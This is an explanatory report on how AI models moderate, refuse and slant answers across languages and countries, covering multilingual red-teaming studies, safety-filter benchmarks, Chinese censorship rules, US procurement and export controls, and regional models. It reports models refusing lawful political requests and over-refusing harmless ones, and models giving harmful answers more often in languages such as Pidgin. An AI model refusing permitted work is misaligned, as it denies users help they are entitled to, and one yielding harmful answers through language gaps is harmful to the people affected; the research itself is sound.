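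Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that Zulu stands out because scarce training text makes models overcautious, because software splits long Zulu words into fragments that resemble forbidden terms, or because the bias is intentional. A failure to understand a Zulu statement could also look like moderation, since their definition of soft moderation includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification.

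The Zulu figure also does not measure how much harmless speech the models block. Many of the prompts were hateful or dangerous, and the researchers counted a reply that disagreed with an insult to gay people as soft moderation.

Chinese models moderated political and religious statements more heavily than the other models, especially when the statements concerned China. On religion in China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4 per cent of its replies, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers ran DeepSeek's downloadable model on their own computers, the figure was about 24 per cent. An extra filter on the online service could explain the difference between the two DeepSeek figures, but the downloaded model's moderation must come from its training. Across all subjects, the online service gave softly moderated replies slightly more often than the downloaded model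 (26.8 against 23.2 per cent), although the paper's abstract states the reverse.

The country a prompt was sent through also seemed to matter. Replies to prompts sent through Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 per cent, compared with an average of 29.8. But only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok were available there, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the strictest model in the study, so the mix of models may explain the result. In Cuba and Iran, DeepSeek was the only one of the eight online models that answered. This lack of choice may restrict users there more than any difference in moderation.

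### Harm that gets through

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together evidence that models produced unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. The problem was much worse when a request mixed languages, as many speakers of Hindi and Arabic do every day. It appeared in text written by ordinary users as well as in deliberate attacks. When developers edited a fact in a model in English, the change often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

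The synthesis is based on four studies from the same research group, and its comparison across languages covers open models such as Llama and Qwen. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions in Africa, but with an important complication.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all now old, with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged the replies. Most of the models gave harmful answers more often in Pidgin than in English. Several seemed safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because they had not understood the requests, and some repeated the question or produced stock phrases. Qwen3 32B understood 99 per cent of the English requests and 8 per cent of the Yoruba ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood more than 90 per cent in every language and gave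 relatively few harmful answers in any of them, so a model can become more capable in Yoruba without becoming more dangerous.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu, and found that many replies failed to help with a harmful request only because the text was garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make such a model look safe. Some of what Lipphardt and colleagues recorded as caution in Zulu may also have been garbled or incomplete text.

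Azime and colleagues also tested dedicated filters on pairs of requests, one safe and one unsafe, about the same local situation. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 or less out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard models mostly missed harm, while the other filters mostly flagged harmless requests. A Hausa speaker could face either problem, depending on which filter a company uses.

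### Harms missing from the list

A safety filter can read a language well and still miss a harm that its makers did not list. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on requests that broke rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions, written in languages that include Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish. Among filters that use general lists of harms, the largest Qwen3Guard caught 44 per cent of violations in the simplest requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 30 per cent and OpenAI's standard moderation tool caught about 1 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which can apply rules supplied by its operator, caught 94 per cent when given the relevant rule, but it also flagged 27 per cent of permitted requests.

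Some of the rules concern how companies should develop AI, so a missed violation does not always involve dangerous content. The rules also come from official documents, so they reflect governments' ideas of harm.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started instead from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. GPT-5 turned these into rules for how a chatbot should behave, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 out of 100 when the rules and conversations were in English, and 78.3 when both were in African languages. Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of harm categories, fell from 50.2 to 37.6.

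Machine translation may account for part of the fall. The team discarded three-quarters of the Igbo test items because the translations were poor. The results also suggest that local rules do not need to be written in a local language. When the conversations were in African languages, 11 of the 15 models did better with the rules in English.

Lists of harms written outside South Asia may omit caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) tested whether 11 models apply stereotypes when a person's group is only implied. A question might mention that one person wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, and then ask about character without giving enough information to answer, so the right reply is "unknown". Of the six kinds of group tested, caste produced the strongest bias and gender the weakest. Across all six, models with downloadable weights showed more than six times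 as much bias when a question implied the group as when it named the group.

Adding sample answers to the prompt reduced implied bias by 79 per cent overall, yet caste bias remained four times as high as any other kind. The caste questions came from a different source than the rest, so they may have been more likely to provoke stereotypes. The study tested chat models rather than filters, but its results suggest why a filter that looks for the names of groups would miss much of this bias. One Llama model declined to apply a stereotype to a "Muslim" but applied one to someone who prays five times a day.

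*AMBEDKAR* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek V3 showed caste bias, favouring dominant groups such as Brahmins and underrepresenting marginalised ones such as Valmikis. Its method is less convincing. In one test sentence, the model has to name the group whose physical power made it India's nobility, and the paper treats the answer "Kshatriyas", the traditional warrior class, as biased. But that answer can describe how the caste system ranked people without endorsing the ranking.

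In Nigeria, too, models handled a local harm worst. Anyanwu and colleagues tested four kinds of request, and in Pidgin the ones that succeeded most often were for stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic, regional, religious or gender groups. Models refused few of these requests in any of the three languages tested, including English, so poor comprehension cannot be the whole explanation.

Sometimes people dispute the moderation rule itself. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examines Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. The study's Arab annotators, who came from six countries, generally agreed with the removal of hate speech, even when it targeted Israelis. They largely disagreed with the removal of posts that supported Palestinians or their resistance and contained no hate speech. Facebook may have judged that these posts broke its other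 rules. Even a filter that understood Arabic perfectly would not settle this disagreement, and Israeli annotators might have judged the posts differently. The study concerns a social network, so it does not show how chatbots treat Palestinian speech.

Developers in the region can write their own lists, but these also favor some values over others. *FanarGuard* (2025), which describes a filter for Arabic chatbots, gives its highest cultural score to answers that strongly respect religious and cultural expectations, and to neutral answers on subjects that are not sensitive. Such a scale could catch insults that a general list would miss, but it could also give a low score to an answer that helps a Tunisian woman argue for equal inheritance.

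Even a familiar category such as sexism is hard to apply. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared models on Arabic dialects and found that those with similar overall scores could make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra could flag religious discussion of modesty that annotators did not consider sexist, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as praise or advice about women's duties. The annotators often disagreed with each other, and the usual practice of keeping only the majority label hides this.

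### What wider coverage costs

Producing reliable training examples is a bigger obstacle to covering more languages than computing power. The smaller version in *HaloGuard 1.0* took eight hours to train on two high-end chips. But the models that translated the harmful requests used as examples typically refused 5 to 20 per cent of them in each language, and more in low-resource languages. In a trial with Amharic, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. The developers therefore switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which leaves more room for errors in the languages where they are hardest to spot.

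Adding languages can also weaken a filter in English. HaloGuard first added translations without limits, but harmless examples took up too much of the training set and the filter caught less harmful content in English tests. HaloGuard then capped the number of examples from every language except English. This is a reasonable way to protect the filter's largest market, but it means that English performance limits how much the filter can improve in other languages.

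Some developers rely on similarities between languages to reduce the labelled data they need. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a filter on 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each group. Speakers of the other 87 depend on a filter trained without labelled examples in their language. People who can check the results are also scarce. Abdullahi and colleagues had native speakers review translations in only four of their ten languages.

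The best commercial models now do much better than the filters. In tests by Azime and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for handling risk in African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna, but the gap between languages was small for both models. It was much larger for Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 32.2 in African languages and 76.0 in English. A start-up in Lagos or Addis Ababa that chooses a small, free model to save money may therefore give its users much weaker protection than a commercial model would.

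## Laws and government pressure on developers

Governments can influence the limits that companies set on their models in several ways. Binding content rules, such as China's, forbid certain answers, so developers must change their training data, post-training or filters to comply. Purchasing conditions cover only the models a government buys, but a developer may change its model for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate version. Export controls determine who may use a model but don't change its answers. Informal pressure, such as a minister's public complaint, can affect either answers or access, and some of it may never become public.

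### How China regulates chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu quote the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

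Technical standards set numerical requirements for these broad terms, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Before release, a developer must test its model on 2,000 questions covering the risks listed in the standards. The model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions, but the companies most likely write those questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing many legitimate questions close to a sensitive subject. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

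The rules affect several stages of production. After a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Companies have reason to go further than the law requires, because they can be fined or shut down for a forbidden answer, while an unnecessary refusal usually does them little harm.

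### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that it had censored on social media. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

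The results for errors were less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the GPT range at about 8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer could result from censorship or from a gap in the model's knowledge, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that the error rate does not distinguish between them.

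All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that Chinese training text alone cannot explain the refusals. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a Chinese company may choose different training text from an American one in both languages. More convincingly, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about regulations or historical events that people in China can discuss openly. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should have done about as badly on these.

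ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Measures took effect. That timing is consistent with the law increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the difference. The questions and seven of the nine models date from 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. They tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and GPT-5.5. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86 per cent of requests about China, 24 per cent of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave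 a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Because the requests were otherwise the same, general caution cannot explain the gap.

Whether a request involved organising people also affected refusals more than whether it criticised the government. The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests that involved mobilising others and 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. Even for activities that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 per cent for expressing an opinion to 54 per cent for mobilising others. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together. But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone.

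Two other results complicate the contrast between countries. The American models also treated China as a special case, refusing 23 per cent of requests about it and none about the foreign democracy. Chinese law is unlikely to be the direct cause, and the pattern resembles the Oversight Board's finding that models often refuse to criticise restrictive governments. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful ones to check whether Chinese models are more cautious about politics in particular. The Chinese and American groups differed by 18.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when they left out two permissive American models, so averages by country can depend heavily on which companies a study includes.

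Counting refusals also misses much of the slant in Chinese answers. In the same study, 23 per cent of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 answers in Chinese from four models. Qwen used the Communist Party's framing in 94 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 78 per cent. Users have less reason to suspect a restriction when a model gives a fluent official account than when it refuses.

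### Questions about Kenya or Brazil

For most people in the Global South, a chatbot's answers about their own country matter more than its answers about Tiananmen Square. In April 2026, the CEIAS analysis tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, more than half of them in the Global South, including Nigeria, Kenya, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the subject of the question. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

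| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The models' answers depended on the topic, whatever the country's relations with China. They answered questions about food, geography or education normally. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, Kimi used official Chinese phrasing, such as "non-interference in internal affairs", 69 per cent of the time. All four models did badly on questions about a country's policy on Taiwan, with failure rates from 42 per cent for GLM to 86 per cent for Qwen. Taiwan accounts for more than half of Qwen's average failure rate in English, so Qwen was fairly reliable on the other nine topics.

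These results also qualify Pan and Xu's finding that a model's origin matters more than the language of the question. For three of the four models, switching to Mandarin roughly doubled the problem or made it much worse. Most users in Nairobi or São Paulo do not write in Mandarin, so the English figures are more relevant to them, although answers in Swahili or Portuguese could differ from both.

The test has several weaknesses. It asked each question once in each language and used another company's model as the judge. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions. It included no American models and scored only material about China, so it could not detect an American framing of Kenyan politics. Even so, the high rates for Kimi and DeepSeek suggest that rules written to protect one government can worsen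 answers about many others.

### Neutrality as a condition of American contracts

The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July, sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them. The Federal Register (2025) text also says that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so its idea of neutrality partly reflects the administration's side in an American dispute.

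The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Sellers must provide a use policy, a summary of the model's training and tests, and a way to report biased answers. If an agency needs more assurance, it can ask about system prompts, blocked types of answer, and tests that compare paired political prompts. It can also ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. If a seller refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The guidance does not cover national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the Office renews it.

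Departments have added their own requirements. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires bias testing before use, extends the contract terms to subcontractors and gives priority to American-developed AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a similar clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Their concerns included the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The agency made some changes that industry groups had requested, and its rules took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

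These conditions could affect users abroad if companies change their main models to win American contracts. Companies have a strong incentive to comply because the government is, according to Axios (2025), the technology industry's biggest buyer. But the rules are not evidence that any model's answers have changed, and a company can leave its main model alone and write a special system prompt for federal customers. A seller could also satisfy an agency with tests built on American politics, like those OpenAI and Anthropic already run. Under the guidance, agencies will only sometimes need to compare models across several languages.

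### When Washington cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do what the government had seen Fable do.

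Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

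A hospital in Nairobi that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost the model without notice for almost three weeks. A hospital in Chicago would have lost it too, but only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. A company that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans and cut off everyone else. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. The order shows that a government can remove a foreign customer's access overnight, however well the model represents that customer's views. It does not show that the model was biased, because it did not concern political opinions.

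The government also used less formal methods. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. That month the administration also set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models, but by October it had not published the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that it was therefore unclear whether the system prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. For example, a ministry in Jakarta that wanted early access to test a model in Indonesian would not know whether the company was allowed to grant it.

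### India, Turkey and South-East Asia

Governments in the Global South also put pressure on developers. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google responded that it had acted quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics.

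On 1 March, the ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. After start-ups and investors objected, it dropped the permission requirement two weeks later but still wanted companies to label such models. Meanwhile, Google announced that Gemini would restrict its answers about India's coming election. Google had already said in December 2023 that it would limit Gemini's answers about elections, so the restriction was not necessarily a concession to the minister, though it looked like one. The dispute may have influenced how Google applied the policy in India, but the timing alone does not prove it.

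In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on posts in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The order covered published posts, not the model's training. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise Turkey's authorities, but the Board did not test how Grok answers users in Turkey.

Both governments were protecting a leader, but pressure from Southern governments can also protect the public. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Such demands are not always censorship, nor do they always defend local values.

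### Country versions of ChatGPT

A company can respond to such demands by making different versions of its chatbot for different countries. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that it was unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT for governments.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version of ChatGPT to change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any added information. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods, and exploring pilots elsewhere.

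This policy would clearly improve on the unexplained or falsely explained refusals that the Oversight Board found. A student in Bangkok would at least know that Thai law had affected an answer about the king. But the promises on factual balance and disclosure apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model must still follow the company's bans on persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation, but the document's disclosure promise does not cover that chatbot.

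OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", but people often disagree about whether a dispute concerns values or facts. A government may regard its account of a border conflict or a massacre as part of the national culture. The pilot in Estonia, a democracy with a free press, is an easy test. A version for a country that punishes criticism of its rulers would show more about how OpenAI applies its policy under pressure.

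### Do Chinese models widen the choice?

Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. One argument for using them in the Global South is that they give users more control. A university in Dakar that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if Senegal's relations with the United States or China break down. It can also retrain the model on Senegalese text, which it could not do as freely with a commercial American chatbot.

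Chinese models can also add a different view of some disputes. In the historical conflicts that Salnikov and colleagues tested, a Qwen model took sides less often than GPT-4o mini. Chinese political limits may not matter much for other subjects. A China Media Project investigation cited by CEIAS found that Qwen3's internal instructions called for positive answers about China but "neutral and objective" ones about Kenya.

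The case against these models is that some of their limits remain when users download them. Other limits apply only to the provider's online service. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 19 models, found that Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 requests involving claims critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could answer. Someone running their own copy would avoid that filter. But training also leaves limits in the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's restrictions appeared in several languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it associates with the Chinese government's positions.

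Users may not know they face these limits. Pan and Xu warn that a foreign company building on a Chinese model could pass on the model's censorship without realising it. They point to concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen. Kenyan citizens who use a government chatbot will probably not know which company's model it runs on, so they have no reason to compare its answers with another model's.

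A developer can try to retrain a model to remove unwanted limits, but this takes skill and money, and someone must first notice the problem. The risk depends on the subject. Nothing in these studies suggests that a farmer in Zambia would get worse advice on fertiliser because a model is Chinese. A journalist in Manila who asks for the Philippines' position on the South China Sea has more reason to worry, since all four models in the CEIAS test often failed on that topic. Even a model made in the region's largest developing country can replace a Southern government's position with Beijing's.

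An American model would still limit the journalist in some ways, because American models often refuse political requests about China. She has more choice with both kinds of model, especially if she knows where each is weak. If her newspaper replaces its American model with a Chinese one because it is cheaper, she may lose as many viewpoints as she gains.

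## Local models, consultation and disclosure as remedies

The journalist in Manila could also look for a model made in her own region. *Western Bias in AI* (Noor and Kanitroj, 2025) describes developers across Southeast Asia who are building models in Thai, Malay, Indonesian and Khmer to challenge the dominance of American and Chinese ones. Building a local model changes the training text and sometimes the post-training, while public consultation can change the rules that guide post-training. Disclosure could help outsiders work out which stage needs correcting, though it doesn't change the model itself.

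### What a local model inherits

A developer who trains a model from scratch chooses all of its training text but must pay for all of the computing. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model with one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model predicted the last word of a passage better than any other tested model with fewer than seven billion parameters, but it scored close to chance on hard science questions, as did every other tested model with fewer than two billion.

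Continuing the pretraining of another company's base model on local text costs less than training a model from scratch. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. LatamGPT, a Latin American model, has 70 billion parameters and a budget of 300 billion tokens (Florez, 2026, *Latam GPT*), which comes to about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model of this size from scratch on two trillion tokens would take almost seven times as many. Fine-tuning a finished chat model on local example answers is usually the cheapest method.

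The cheaper methods leave more of the original model in place. Bladon and Bent found a strong lean towards China in Qwen 2.5's chat model but not in its base model. A developer who fine-tuned the chat model could have inherited that lean, and would have avoided most of it by starting from the base model. Even a base model keeps what it learned from the text its original developer chose.

### LatamGPT's gains and losses

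Chile launched LatamGPT in February 2026 to combat bias in an industry centred on the United States, as Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reported. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which leads the project, allocated about $300,000, and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean committed another $250,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities*. The total is a fifth of what the Olmo team estimates the computing for its larger model would cost.

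The Latam-GPT team continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model, then trained it on example answers. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the project's sources. The project's model card, in a copy posted by the user StudioRose95, puts the corpus at about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries. The list omits Haiti and Jamaica, and the team optimised the model only for Spanish, Portuguese and English, so speakers of Quechua or Haitian Creole may gain little from it.

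CENIA released LatamGPT in June without test results, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026). He compared the model with Meta's chat version of the same Llama model and with two newer, smaller models from Google and Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of his tests, all in Spanish.

| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
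|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: Latin American culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: general knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

LatamGPT scored slightly higher than Meta's version on knowledge of the region but much lower on general reasoning. The gain on CHOCLO is small but consistent across easy, intermediate and hard questions. On Trueque, the 2.6-point gap amounts to 13 questions in a single run, which could be chance. Gemma easily outscored both models on that test. CENIA released both cultural tests, so they may suit its own training data better than an outsider's test would.

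Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. He can't confirm this because CENIA has not released the version that predates the example answers. Alternatively, Meta's post-training may have been better. Whatever the cause, a newer general model may better serve a teacher in Bogotá who wants help with both local history and arithmetic.

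A second test had similar results. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) turned Wikipedia articles into more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions on the culture of 20 Latin American countries. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0 per cent of the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 83.9 per cent for Mistral's medium-sized model. Every model did better on questions about Spain, where PatagonIA scored 86.9 per cent. The questions about Spain may have been easier, but local specialisation had not given PatagonIA a clear advantage in its own region.

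All these tests measure knowledge. They do not show whether LatamGPT describes a coup, a mining dispute or American foreign policy differently from Llama, and that comparison would test more directly for the bias LatamGPT was meant to combat.

Araujo argues that the project's data may outlast the model. Other developers could train on the same text, or let a chatbot search it before answering. Searching the text would depend on a carefully chosen collection, because an ordinary web search does not guarantee local sources. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared four chatbots with search engines on questions about news events in the region, and found that the chatbots used news that was less local and less diverse.

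Tech Policy Press also objects on commercial grounds that a large American company could adapt its own model to Latin America at little cost. That would be a success if the aim is better answers, but it would not give the region more control. LatamGPT itself provides only some control. Euronews (2026) reported that its first version was developed in Amazon's cloud, with later training planned for a supercomputer in northern Chile. In October, Microsoft agreed to give the project $250,000 in cloud credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The credits are worth almost half of the project's original budget.

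### SEA-LION's changing foundations

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, has more public funding. It is one of two projects in a S$70 million Singaporean government programme, according to the minister Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Singapore is rich, but most of the languages the models cover are those of poorer neighbouring countries.

AI Singapore, the national programme that makes SEA-LION, trained the first version from scratch. It has since built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* describes as "inheriting their strengths". One edition of version 4 started from Gemma 3, with help from Google's cloud division (Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*), and another from a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program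 drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that adapting the Qwen model added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or one for every 360 in the original training.

That edition ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in the region's languages, which is good evidence that it handles those languages well. But SEA-HELM covers tasks such as translation, summarising, reasoning and cultural knowledge, so a high score does not show how the model describes the South China Sea dispute.

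The May 2026 release depends on Alibaba even more. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team trained Qwen3.6 to imitate a larger Qwen model, using examples in English and Southeast Asian languages. This technique, called distillation, teaches the smaller model to copy the probabilities the larger one gives each possible next word. It can pass on opinions and refusals as well as fluency. The Qwen model in the CEIAS study often failed on questions about countries' policies on Taiwan, so someone should test SEA-LION on the same questions before a newsroom relies on it. AI Singapore also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety", which leaves that work to whoever builds a service on it.

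### Indian models and Indian opinion

The most thorough test of whether local models share local values comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

They first asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as the importance of God, and placed the answers on a map of national values. When asked in English without further context, all six Indian models were farther from the average Indian on this map than the average American was.

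Next, they used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans had given different answers in surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared each model's spread of answers with each country's, on a scale where 1 means identical, and calculated its lean as follows:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

Dividing by the difference between the two countries' answers makes questions comparable, because a model's similarity to India and its similarity to the United States can't differ much when Indians and Americans answer alike. A lean of +1 means complete agreement with Indians and −1 complete agreement with Americans. For example, if a model's similarity is 0.50 to India and 0.61 to the United States, and the countries' similarity to each other is 0.50, the lean is −0.11 ÷ (1 − 0.50), or −0.22. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model tested,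 had an average lean of −0.22. No model leaned significantly towards India.

A model can lean towards American opinion without answering as Americans do. Asked about military rule, 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians called it a very bad way to govern, while Sarvam-M gave that answer 98 per cent of the time. Part of the American lean measured by the formula therefore comes from the model giving the same answer nearly every time, so its answers vary less than those of either public.

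Local training did not reliably add knowledge either. On 46 questions about Indian customs, three of the four Indian models whose starting model is known did worse than the general chat model from the same family, and one did slightly better. The largest fall was on 29 situations involving Indian etiquette, where Sarvam-M scored 35 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the Mistral model it was built from. Sarvam-M answered, for example, that it was acceptable to pass the salt with the left hand. Agarwal and colleagues repeated each question many times, which reduces random variation in the answers but does not make up for having so few questions. They report a fall from 81 to 79 per cent on the customs questions as statistically significant, but the difference is only about one question in 46.

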